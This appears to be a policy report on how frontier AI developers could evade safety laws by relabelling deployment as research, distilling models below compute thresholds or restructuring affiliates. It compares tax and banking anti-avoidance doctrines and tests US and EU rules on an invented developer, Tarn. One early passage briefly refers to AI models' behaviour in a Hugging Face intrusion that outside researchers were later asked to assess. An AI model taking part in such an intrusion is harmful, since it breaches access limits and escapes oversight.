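There are too few AI developers for the statistical comparisons that exposed gaming at banks and Chinese manufacturers, but the small number makes gaming easier to notice when it involves a public release. Journalists asked Google about the missing Gemini card within about a week, and a small nonprofit found the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's documents. Companies in a concentrated industry can still exploit categories openly. Yew and colleagues give the example of Chrysler, which designed a car released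 in 2001 to count as a light truck and face milder environmental rules.

Internal work gets much less scrutiny. AI regulators mostly receive summaries written by the developer, whereas bank supervisors receive regular filings, and Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with access to monitoring data. Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face intrusion because the victim noticed it, but an internal model that stayed inside its developer's network would leave no outside victim to notice. Employees may partly fill the gap, since California protects certain staff who report problems, though Kwon and Casper found no similar protection in New York's law. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, but only after the harm had occurred.

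AI developers have a reputation to protect, which conduit sponsors largely did not, because few people outside finance had heard of a conduit before 2007. A developer sells its models to companies and governments that care about security, and its researchers can leave for a competitor. Google published more after the criticism, but it had already promised to, so the criticism may have affected only the timing. OpenAI still had not published a report on GPT-4.1 months after the complaints.

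These differences make an elaborate restructuring, such as setting up a separate research institute to train a developer's models, less likely than the bank evidence alone would suggest. The savings are modest, and the company would have to give up control or hide that it had kept it. Easier moves are more plausible: calling a release a preview, reading an ambiguous commitment narrowly, or keeping a capable model in internal testing for longer. The Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex disputes resemble the first two. There is no comparable evidence either way on internal testing, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

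## Anti-avoidance clauses and substance-over-form tests

Lawmakers cannot foresee every preview, internal test or affiliated institute that a developer might use to fit an exemption. Tax authorities have had the same problem for about a century, and bank regulators had it with conduits. Both now use anti-avoidance clauses, which deny the benefit of an arrangement made to escape a rule, and substance-over-form tests, which classify an activity by what it does rather than by its label or legal structure. Courts have applied the tax versions the longest, but the cases show little about how much avoidance these rules prevent.

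### The American economic substance doctrine

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court refused a tax benefit for a corporate reorganisation that met the literal terms of the statute, because one of the companies involved never did any other business. Later courts developed this into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, reproduce the wording. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both of these tests:

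- it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", leaving aside federal income tax;
- the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it, again leaving aside federal income tax.

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) applied the doctrine to an elaborate scheme. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications group, owned most of the Belgian company Telenet through a subsidiary. In December 2018 the subsidiary sold this stake to the group's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Under a 2017 law, the group could treat the gain as a deductible dividend, but only up to the amount of Telenet's accumulated earnings. The scheme therefore worked as follows:

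1. In three steps over a few days, the group reorganised the Telenet companies in ways that created about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper.
2. It then sold the stake before the end of the year. Liberty Global would normally have owed tax on the new earnings, but that tax applied only if Telenet still had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year.
3. It used the untaxed earnings to deduct the whole gain, and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

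Liberty Global admitted that the reorganisation failed both tests. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because it had followed the tax code to the letter and used ordinary business steps, such as choosing a company's legal form. The court rejected this argument and judged the whole scheme as one transaction, since the group would probably not have reorganised Telenet without the planned sale. The judges reasoned that otherwise tax advisers could protect any scheme by adding an ordinary step. They ignored the reorganisation, which eliminated the paper earnings and made the gain taxable.

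A court could apply a substance-over-form test to a developer's dealings with a research institute. The developer's grant to the institute, the institute's training of a model and the licence that lets the developer use the model might each look ordinary. Judged together, they might amount to the developer training its own model.

The case also supports having a general rule as a backup. The US Treasury had tried to close this loophole with a regulation, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The general doctrine still applied, but the process was slow. The appeal judgment came more than seven years after the sale, and the full court did not refuse to rehear the case until August 2026, in the Tenth Circuit's order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

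Judge Eid, who dissented both times, thought the majority had left the doctrine with no clear limit. Eid wrote that the majority was giving the government "a blank check" by relying on what Congress intended. The tax code lets companies make many choices for tax reasons alone, such as whether to finance a business with debt or shares. Eid would apply the doctrine only where a statutory term depends on economic reality, as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. The US Tax Court also treated relevance as a separate question in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), so American courts disagree about when the doctrine applies.

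The disagreement would affect some AI exemptions more than others. "Research" and "evaluating" describe activities, so even on Eid's narrower view a court could ask whether a developer is really doing them. A computing threshold is more like the choice between debt and shares. A legislature that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations has arguably accepted that some developers will train models with slightly fewer. A general substance test would therefore be more effective against a sham research programme than against a model trained just below the threshold.

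The doctrine also has its own penalty. A taxpayer that loses owes an extra 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is generally no defence. An AI law could similarly impose a higher fine on a developer that relied on an exemption without telling the regulator.

It is hard to say how much avoidance the doctrine has prevented, because the tax authority, the IRS, chooses which cases to fight, and there is no judgment when a company abandons a scheme for fear of the doctrine. For years the IRS rarely used the 2010 version. Congress itself had acknowledged that the doctrine should apply sparingly, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022). In 2022 the IRS loosened its internal safeguards and began to raise the doctrine in many more audits, and in *Patel*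 it won the 40% penalty against taxpayers who had paid supposed insurance companies. The IRS took twelve years to make much use of the rule, so a similar clause in an AI law might do little without a regulator willing to invoke it.

### European and British versions

Since 2019, an EU directive against tax avoidance has required member states to ignore certain arrangements when they calculate a company's tax. A main purpose of the arrangement must be to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the tax law. The arrangement must also be "non-genuine", meaning the company did not set it up for "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality".

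The EU's Court of Justice had already developed a similar test for value added tax (VAT) in the *Halifax* case of 2006. Halifax, a British bank, wanted to build call centres. Because most banking services are exempt from VAT, the bank could recover less than 5% of the VAT on the construction. It routed the work through subsidiaries in order to recover all of it. The court held that such an arrangement is abusive if two things are true:

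- it meets the formal conditions of the law but produces a tax advantage contrary to the law's purpose;
- objective factors show that its essential aim is to obtain that advantage.

The court left it to the British tribunal to apply the test to the bank. It also ruled that tax authorities may treat the parties as if the abusive transactions had not happened, but may not impose a penalty for abuse unless a clear and unambiguous legal provision allows one.

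The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, adopted in 2013, is deliberately narrow. It applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", a standard lawyers call the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge finds an arrangement unreasonable, the rule does not apply if somebody else could reasonably defend it. The statute lists three considerations: whether the results fit the principles and policy of the tax rules, whether the arrangement includes contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules.

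HMRC, the British tax authority, has to prove its case. Before it can apply the rule, it must also obtain an opinion from an advisory panel whose members come from outside HMRC. The opinion doesn't bind a court, but the court must take it into account. Parliament added a 60% penalty in 2016.

These rules differ most for a company with mixed motives, which would be the usual situation at an AI developer.

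| Rule | What makes an arrangement fail | A company with a real commercial reason as well as a tax motive |
|---|---|---|
| US section 7701(o) | No real change in position, or no substantial non-tax purpose | Passes if the reason is substantial and its position really changes |
| EU directive on company tax | A main purpose is a tax advantage that defeats the law, and the arrangement is not genuine | May fail for any part of the arrangement that the reason does not explain |
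| *Halifax* test | The result defeats the law's purpose, and the essential aim is the advantage | Usually passes |
| UK anti-abuse rule | Nobody could reasonably regard it as reasonable | Passes if a reasonable person could defend it |

The effect of the EU rule would be hard to isolate, because many member states already had general rules and the same directive introduced other measures, including limits on interest deductions. The British rule is easier to date, but it covers only extreme arrangements, so it would not stop most avoidance even if it succeeded every time. The audits of Chinese manufacturers showed that enforcement also has limits when the label concerns research.

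### How bank regulators repaired their rules

The Basel II agreement of 2004 required supervisors to set capital for securitisations according to "economic substance rather than legal form". In a securitisation, a bank turns loans into securities for investors. If the bank rescued those investors without any legal duty to do so, it had to hold capital against all the assets in that securitisation as if it had never sold them.

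European banks began to apply Basel II only in 2007 and 2008, so the instruction had little chance to prevent the build-up of conduits. The standard version of the rules also set fixed conversion factors for qualifying liquidity guarantees, 20% for those of a year or less and 50% for longer ones. A supervisor who thought that a short guarantee carried the full risk of the assets would have had to argue against the 20% factor in the same agreement. A general substance test is likely to be weak where a specific rule already sets the treatment for a label.

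The American accounting change of 2010 replaced the test itself. The old standard depended on who bore most of a vehicle's expected losses, so banks could escape it by selling expected loss notes. Under the new standard, a bank must consolidate a vehicle if it has both:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance;
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the vehicle.

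A bank that managed a conduit and guaranteed its commercial paper would meet both conditions, and it could no longer avoid consolidating the conduit by selling an expected loss note. Regulators ended the capital exemption for consolidated conduits in the same year and let banks phase in the cost.

The change had a large effect on credit cards. The credit card loans that American banks reported rose by more than $300 billion in the spring of 2010 because the banks had brought existing pools of card debt back onto their balance sheets. The effect on conduits is harder to measure because that market had been shrinking since the run of 2007.

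Under the new standard, a bank still doesn't have to consolidate a fund that someone else controls. Some banks give up real control and risk, as regulators wanted. But a bank can also lend heavily to a fund that an unrelated firm manages, which leaves it with part of the risk but no control. The private credit funds described earlier often fit this pattern, so the new standard may have encouraged arrangements that separate control from risk.

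In 2017 the Basel Committee issued guidelines on "step-in risk", the danger that a bank will rescue a vehicle it has no duty to support, perhaps to protect its reputation with investors. Under the guidelines, banks should examine the vehicles they don't consolidate for signs such as sponsorship, influence over decisions, a shared brand and investors who expect a rescue. The committee's first proposal, in 2015, included ways to calculate a capital charge, but the final version has no automatic charge and relies on banks to assess themselves and report to supervisors. The guidelines are flexible, but they brought no sudden rise in required capital that economists could measure, and they depend on the judgement of banks that have a financial reason not to find step-in risk.

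### Clauses in Californian and New York bills

California's vetoed bill of 2024 contained a clause that looks at first like a remedy for the research-institute problem. Under *SB 1047*, a court had to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if it found both of the following:

- when they developed their corporate structure, the companies took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability";
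- because of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an order to stop the conduct.

The clause concerned who pays after a violation and did not reclassify a model or an activity. Suppose a developer sets up an affiliate that trains a model with $200 million of computing power, breaks the law and causes harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million. If the developer deliberately left the affiliate with only $1 million, a court could collect the rest from the developer. If the affiliate has $500 million, it can pay the penalty itself, so the clause is unlikely to apply. The clause also would not help if the affiliate's work was lawfully exempt, because there would be no violation.

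The bill would still have gone further than ordinary Californian law. According to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a court that wants to hold a parent company liable must find that the two companies share interests and ownership, and that treating them as separate would be unjust. Epps & Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains that liability doesn't usually pass directly between sister companies. The bill would have let a court hold a sister company liable without going through the common owner.

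Another part of SB 1047 would have done more to prevent relabelling. The bill required developers to assess a model and put safeguards in place before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law. Engineers who used an unreleased model to write ordinary product code would have triggered these duties, whatever the company called the project. "Exclusively" is much stricter than the "primary purpose" test in the later state laws. An early draft also let developers exempt models they themselves judged free of hazardous capabilities. Legislators removed this "limited duty exemption", which the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis lists among the proposed deletions.

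Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), a company that bought a frontier model took over the developer's duties only if the seller transferred "full intellectual property rights", including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them. A developer that moved a model to an institute but kept a right to use it would have remained responsible. Like the accounting test, this rule depends on what the original owner keeps.

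The transfer clause had a possible gap, because the same definition excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent they were doing academic research. A company could have given a model outright to a university and then obtained a new licence from it. Whether the company had "retained" a right would have depended on whether a court treated the gift and the licence as one transaction, as the Tenth Circuit did with Liberty Global's steps.

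The governor signed that version but negotiated a replacement, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The replacement, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, changed several provisions that affect relabelling:

| Provision | First version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of a model | Duties moved only if the seller kept no rights | No such clause, but a large developer's disclosure statement needs renewal when ownership changes |
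| Universities | Any accredited institution, for academic research | Accredited institutions in New York State, for academic research on AI models |
| Internal use | Counted as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance | Not deployment, but large developers report on its catastrophic risks |
| Related companies | No rule that adds them together | Revenue of companies under common control counts together |

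The replacement is better at catching a developer that splits its revenue among subsidiaries, but it is weaker against one that uses a model internally and calls the work research. It is also weaker against an institute that the developer funds but does not formally control, because the institute is not an affiliate.

Both versions define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator could therefore argue that a company and a nominally independent institute were acting together and so formed one developer. But this argument might also help the company. If the two are one person, the institute is arguably not a third party, so under the replacement text, sharing a model with it would not count as deployment.

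### Abuse of rights and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no general anti-avoidance clause, but the Court of Justice applies its test for abuse well beyond tax. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German exporter claimed EU export subsidies for potato products that it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back unaltered. The exporter had met the formal conditions, but the court held that it could still lose the subsidies if the purpose of the rules was not achieved and the exporter had created the conditions artificially to obtain the money. The court has since described the ban on abuse as a general principle of EU law, which suggests it could apply to the AI Act too.

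For the Act's research exemption, a regulator would often not need the doctrine, because the "sole purpose" condition already excludes a model used for product work. The doctrine would be more useful where every part of an arrangement complies with the text, such as when a company puts an ordinary frontier model inside a research-only system, or when a developer publishes a model for free while its commercial arm sells a version fine-tuned just below the one-third limit.

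The regulator would then have to show that the arrangement defeats the purpose of the exemption, which is difficult because the Act has more than one purpose. It would also have to show, from objective facts, that the arrangement's essential aim was to escape the duties. A real scientific or commercial reason would usually defeat the claim. If the court followed *Halifax*, the Commission could require the developer to carry out the duties but could not fine it for abuse alone.

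The doctrine could therefore probably apply to the AI Act, but only in blatant cases. The Commission's power to fine model providers is only months old, so the courts have had little chance to rule on this.

### Signs of operational use

A law could make a substance test more predictable by listing the facts that count. Each sign below that a "research" model is in operational use is adapted from a test in tax, accounting, banking or an AI bill.

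| Sign | Suggests research | Suggests operational use | Test it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | People studying or testing the model | Staff or customers doing their ordinary work | SB 1047's exception for training and "reasonable evaluation" |
| For what output | Findings about the model | Code, designs or decisions that the company relies on | The American test of a real change in economic position |
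| With what revenue | None, or only the cost of the study | Fees, or savings that the company counts on | The accounting test of significant benefits |
| With what access | As many users as the experiment needs | Far more users than it needs, or an outside institute whose access list the developer controls | The British test of contrived steps and the accounting test of power |
| How permanently | Use ends with the study | Other work would stop if the model were switched off | The Basel guidelines on step-in risk |

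When a developer calls an internal model temporary, a regulator could check for the last sign by asking what would happen if the company switched the model off for a week. If product releases would slip, the company depends on the model. Bank supervisors apply a similar test when a bank insists it has no duty to rescue a financial vehicle, asking whether the bank could afford to let the vehicle fail.

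No single sign is enough to show that a model isn't really for research. A safety team might run a model for years to see how its behaviour changes, and a university might let thousands of students use one in a genuine study. Revenue is a weak sign for internal models, which earn no fees, unless the company records what the model saves. Several signs together are more convincing. If 600 engineers use a model every day, the code it writes goes into products and nobody has set an end date, "research prototype" is a poor description of it.

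Developers could try to game this list too, but several of the obvious ways to do so would reduce the activity. A company that limits a model to 20 researchers and keeps its output out of products gives up much of the commercial benefit and exposes fewer people and systems to the model. Other moves would change only how the activity looks, such as ending a project every three months and restarting it under a new name. A regulator would need access logs and computing records for the whole period to notice that.

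### Uncertainty, notice and expertise

Critics of general anti-avoidance rules object that the rules leave people unable to plan. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* says that taxpayers may generally rely on the tax code's detailed rules when planning transactions, but it also describes doctrines under which following those rules is sometimes not enough. The law firm Davis Polk complained that the April ruling in *Liberty Global* gave no meaningful guidance on when the economic substance doctrine applies. Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* reports that IRS examiners had begun to raise the doctrine more often without clear guidance from the courts or the Treasury.

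This objection is stronger for AI than for tax, because tax lawyers can consult decades of cases on what counts as a loss or a debt, while AI developers have almost no cases on what counts as evaluation. A small laboratory might abandon a useful experiment, or refuse to share a model with outside testers, because it could not risk being wrong.

Advance rulings would help by letting a developer ask the regulator whether the exemption covered a project before relying on the exemption. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not give such rulings on the economic substance doctrine, perhaps understandably for an agency with millions of taxpayers, but an AI regulator would receive far fewer requests from frontier developers. A ruling would have to lapse when the facts changed, for instance if the project gained more users than the request stated. Otherwise a company could get approval for a small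 test and then expand it under the same ruling.

A safe harbour offers more certainty because it exempts a defined activity regardless of motive. New York's university exemption is close to one, though the words "to the extent" still leave a court to decide which work is academic research. A safe harbour also creates another notch, so it works best when the qualifying facts are hard to fake. A cap on the number of users is therefore safer than a requirement to state a research purpose.

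Fair notice is a separate concern, because it is harsh to fine a developer for breaking a rule whose meaning a court settled only afterwards. One answer is to follow *Halifax* and make the developer comply without fining it. But then developers have little to lose by trying an avoidance scheme. In the invented example from the beginning, a developer could save €10 million by spending €2 million on restructuring, with a 20% chance that the regulator would reject the arrangement and enforce the duties. Without a fine, the expected gain is (80% × €10 million) − €2 million = €6 million.

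Requiring developers to tell the regulator whenever they rely on an exemption could reduce that gain without a fine for the arrangement itself. If this raised the chance of rejection to 80%, the expected gain would be (20% × €10 million) − €2 million = 0. The law could then penalise only developers that hid their reliance on the exemption or misdescribed the facts, and they would have had fair warning that this was forbidden. This seems better suited to AI than the American penalty, which also applies to taxpayers who disclosed everything and acted in good faith.

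Someone with enough expertise must still judge the answers. A regulator with few AI specialists might accept a plausible research plan that an expert would recognise as a product trial, or reject an unusual but genuine experiment. The British tax panel is one model for getting outside advice on individual cases. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity and members from industry, academia and the open-source community. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. However, the board would have approved regulations and guidance rather than ruling on particular projects.

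A panel that ruled on projects would be hard to staff, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for, own shares in or hope to join the few companies that train them. It would also have to see confidential plans and decide within weeks, before the model became outdated. The rules could require the developer to report incidents and contain the model in the meantime, so that a slow decision would not leave the public less protected than a quick refusal.

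## Ways to draw the boundary, compared on one example

Regulators use an anti-avoidance clause after a developer has found a way around a rule. Lawmakers can also draw the rule's boundary so that there are fewer ways around it. The options for drawing it differ mainly in what brings a developer under the rule, and testing them all on one company is the easiest way to see how much that matters.

### An invented developer

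Tarn is an invented American AI company that takes in $150 million a year. It spent $4 billion on AI development from 2026 to 2028, including $1.1 billion in 2027. It then does the following:

1. From September to December 2028, it trains its first model above the American threshold, Tarn Large, with 2 × 10^26 operations.
2. Throughout 2029, 400 of its engineers use Tarn Large to write product code and to design and run experiments.
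3. In July 2029, it gives 60 partner companies "evaluation" access. They pay nothing for the model but buy $20 million of "technical support".
4. In January 2030, it publishes the weights of Tarn Small under a free licence. It trained this model with 2 × 10^25 operations, largely on text that Tarn Large had written.

Tarn could defend each step. Engineers normally try a new model on their own work, partners find faults, and a small open model helps people who could never run the large one. But Tarn Large had been used for commercial work for a year before Tarn published anything.

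The federal FRONTIER Act bill is useful to test on Tarn because it combines several designs. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act may never pass. Efforts to adopt binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Tarn example assumes Congress passed the House text of 22 July 2026 unchanged in early 2027.

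### A trigger at release

If duties begin only when a developer releases a model, none apply to Tarn's engineers' work in 2029. The partners' access in July would count as a release under both SB 53 and the federal bill, unless its primary purpose was evaluation. The support contracts weaken the claim that evaluation was the main purpose, but a regulator would first have to learn about them. Tarn Small reaches the public, but neither text requires a release report for it because Tarn trained it with a fifth of the computation that defines a frontier model.

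A developer gaming a release trigger would do much the same, keeping the powerful model private and publishing one below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would cover Tarn Small once it was published. Despite its free licence, the model would not qualify for the open-release exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk.

Release is still worth keeping as a checkpoint. Outsiders can see when it happens, and for open weights it is the last chance for a safety assessment to change what people download.

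The federal bill contains wording that would cover Tarn Small, but the wording applies only to emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could issue an order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to any model that a developer later trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs. If the bill's ordinary definition of a frontier model included the same words, Tarn would have to publish a report by the time it released Tarn Small.

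### A trigger based on training compute

A training-compute trigger would cover Tarn from September 2028, four months before its engineers start using the model. Calling the work research would not avoid the trigger, because the number of operations is the same whatever the purpose. Developers can estimate that number before a run starts, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. The same paper warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A developer can look for ways to raise capability without raising the compute that the law counts.

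Distillation is one such way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a plan much like Tarn's, in which a developer trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells a student model that falls below the threshold. The paper notes that the plan depends on how well regulators verify compute reports and whether they check unreleased models. A law could catch Tarn Small either by covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold or by lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

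The tenfold figure is rough. It comes partly from examples such as Orca, which learned from OpenAI's models and took about a tenth of the computation of ChatGPT. In a more direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos also cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. A rule about the teacher model avoids this uncertainty but could burden outsiders, since only six people made Orca. It would be fairer to apply the rule only when the same company, or someone acting for it, made both models.

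A developer can also shift computation from training to inference, which means running the finished model. Many models give better answers with more computation per request, for instance to reason for longer or try several solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference computation can make up for a roughly hundredfold cut in training computation. Tarn could then train a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, run it with up to 1,000 times the usual computation per request, and get roughly the performance of Tarn Large without crossing either the American or the EU threshold. For mathematics and coding, training computation could be cut by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this takes 100,000 to a million times the usual inference computation.

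Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would do this, because the extra cost recurs with every request. That objection is good for a product with millions of users but weaker for Tarn's 400 engineers, whose requests may each be worth a lot. The loophole is therefore most useful for internal deployment, which outsiders see least. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. A regulator would struggle to apply the conversion, because the rate varies by task and a developer can change how much computation a model uses from one request to the next.

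Even counting the training operations is difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a law should count failed runs or a model's continued learning after release. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Tarn Large spent 2029 running experiments that might lead to such a discovery.

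### Moving the threshold, and the EU's one-third rule

A fixed compute threshold starts to cover small developers as computing gets cheaper, and to miss powerful models as training methods improve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how California's SB 1047 addressed these problems in different versions. The May 2024 version also covered models below the threshold if a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded cheap models.

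The FRONTIER Act would deal only with the first problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but it could only release harmless developers from the law, not bring in dangerous ones. If a new method let Tarn match Tarn Large with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover the new model.

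The EU's one-third rule decides when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. For Tarn Small, the limit is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. A partner that fine-tuned the published weights with 5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the original training compute, would stay below the limit.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower figure, 15%, for a related question: when an American law should count fine-tuning towards its compute threshold. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its training computation. In their version, error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15. A 2% reduction in error, roughly the smallest that researchers can reliably detect, therefore requires this much computation:

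0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original, or 14.4% more

By that measure, the partner made a real improvement that the EU rule ignores. But a detectable improvement may not be dangerous, and the formula describes training from scratch, not fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 1% or less of the original computation. Neither percentage reliably indicates danger, though both thresholds would exempt the thousands of people who make small changes to open models.

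Companies could game the one-third rule by splitting the work. If three partners in turn each add 30% to the model they receive, the total grows to 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times the original, and each can claim to have stayed below a third. A regulator would need to add up all the modifications since the first model to prevent this.

### Coverage of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover Tarn in 2027, more than a year before Tarn Large existed, and would still apply during the internal use, the partner access and the release of Tarn Small.

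Company coverage can also address risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or a large group of small models working together. Triggers based on dangerous capabilities give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, and company coverage avoids this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of frontier companies to change more slowly than the technology.

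The FRONTIER Act combines a compute trigger with two higher tiers based on revenue and spending. Over 36 months, a "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

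Tarn is in the large tier, but its annual revenue is well below the $500 million at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. The two texts therefore treat it very differently until the partners get access.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Tarn Large starts | Tarn must report critical safety incidents | Tarn must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor, all within 90 days |
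| Engineers use Tarn Large | No regular reports on internal use | A summary of the risks of internal use, by default every three months |
| Partners get access | Release report unless evaluation is the primary purpose | The same |
| Tarn publishes Tarn Small | No release report | The same |

The 36-month window makes it harder to avoid a tier by timing. Under SB 53, a company on track for $505 million in revenue could delay $10 million of sales from December to January and escape the heaviest duties for all of the next year. The federal bill would check a rolling total every month, so a similar delay would usually postpone the duties by only a month or so. A company that spends steadily could still stay out of the tier, since $25 million a month adds up to only $900 million in any 36 months.

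The Chinese manufacturers relabelled office costs as research to get a tax cut. A rule based on total spending would give Tarn the opposite incentive, to relabel research as office costs. The bill makes this harder by counting spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company's accounts treat it, so calling a project "evaluation" would not lower the total. But the definition does not clearly include the cost of running a finished model for ordinary work. It also counts only amounts "paid or incurred", so Tarn might argue that computing it received free from an investor does not count.

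A larger gap is that a developer falls into each tier only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $4 billion in three years and earned $45 million would not be a large developer, even though a company that sells almost nothing may well be using its best models internally. Similarly, a company that spent $30 billion and earned $4.9 billion would avoid the very large tier, in which a licensed outside organisation must report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate.

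### The word missing from the affiliate definition

SB 53 and the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, both add together the figures of affiliated companies so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting into smaller companies. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's definition lists three kinds of affiliate, all involving control through an intermediary, and never mentions direct control.

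Suppose Tarn had set up a research subsidiary in 2026 to do all the AI development and sell nothing. If Tarn owns it through a holding company, the two are affiliates, and their combined revenue of $450 million over three years puts the subsidiary in the large tier. If Tarn owns it directly, there is no intermediary, so the bill, read literally, would treat the subsidiary as a company with no revenue, and most of its duties would disappear.

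This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well correct it, since counting indirect control but not direct control would be odd. But a developer facing large daily penalties would have a reasonable argument from the text that direct control doesn't count. Adding "directly or" would remove that argument. Even SB 53's wording would not cover an institute that Tarn funded but did not control.

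The spending trigger has a more basic weakness that better drafting cannot fix. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so a company that did this once and little else would spend far less than the $1 billion trigger. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this case by requiring every frontier developer, whatever it spends, to report serious incidents and publish release reports.

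### An exemption with conditions

A law can also keep a research exemption but attach conditions a regulator can check. For example, it could exempt a project from most duties if the developer registers it, gives no more than 50 people access, earns nothing from it and ends it within six months. The developer would still have to contain the model and report incidents.

With 400 engineers using Tarn Large from January 2029, Tarn would lose the exemption on the first day. If it kept to 50 engineers, it would lose the exemption at the end of June. The partner scheme would not qualify because it exceeds the cap. The $20 million in support contracts would also disqualify it if the law counts all payments from people with access. Evidence that the partners sent useful feedback would not change this, because the conditions do not depend on purpose.

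But Tarn could try to get round each condition:

- **The user cap.** Fifty engineers could each run 200 copies of the model as software agents, so that 10,000 copies were working at once. A cap on the computation used to run the model would be harder to defeat.
- **The ban on revenue.** Product code earns no fee when an internal model writes it. The law would also need to exclude projects whose output the company relies on, one of the signs of operational use.
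- **The expiry date.** Tarn could fine-tune the model slightly in June and register it as a new project. The six months should therefore cover every model derived from the first.
- **Separate projects.** Tarn could register eight projects with 50 users each, unless the cap applied to the whole company.

The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to register, but their registration statements cover names, addresses and owners, not what they do with their models. Lawmakers could also require developers to list the projects for which they claim an exemption. They would probably also need to raise the penalty for failing to register, since $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, is small for a company that spends billions.

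### Duties that rise gradually

Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year and all start at 10^26 operations, which makes the threshold a notch. A developer planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations could avoid the whole cost by using about 5% fewer. If the weaker model would earn $1 million a year less, the developer gains $9 million a year.

Now suppose the cost rises in a straight line, from nothing at 0.5 × 10^26 operations to $10 million at 2 × 10^26:

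yearly cost = $10 million × (C − 0.5) ÷ 1.5

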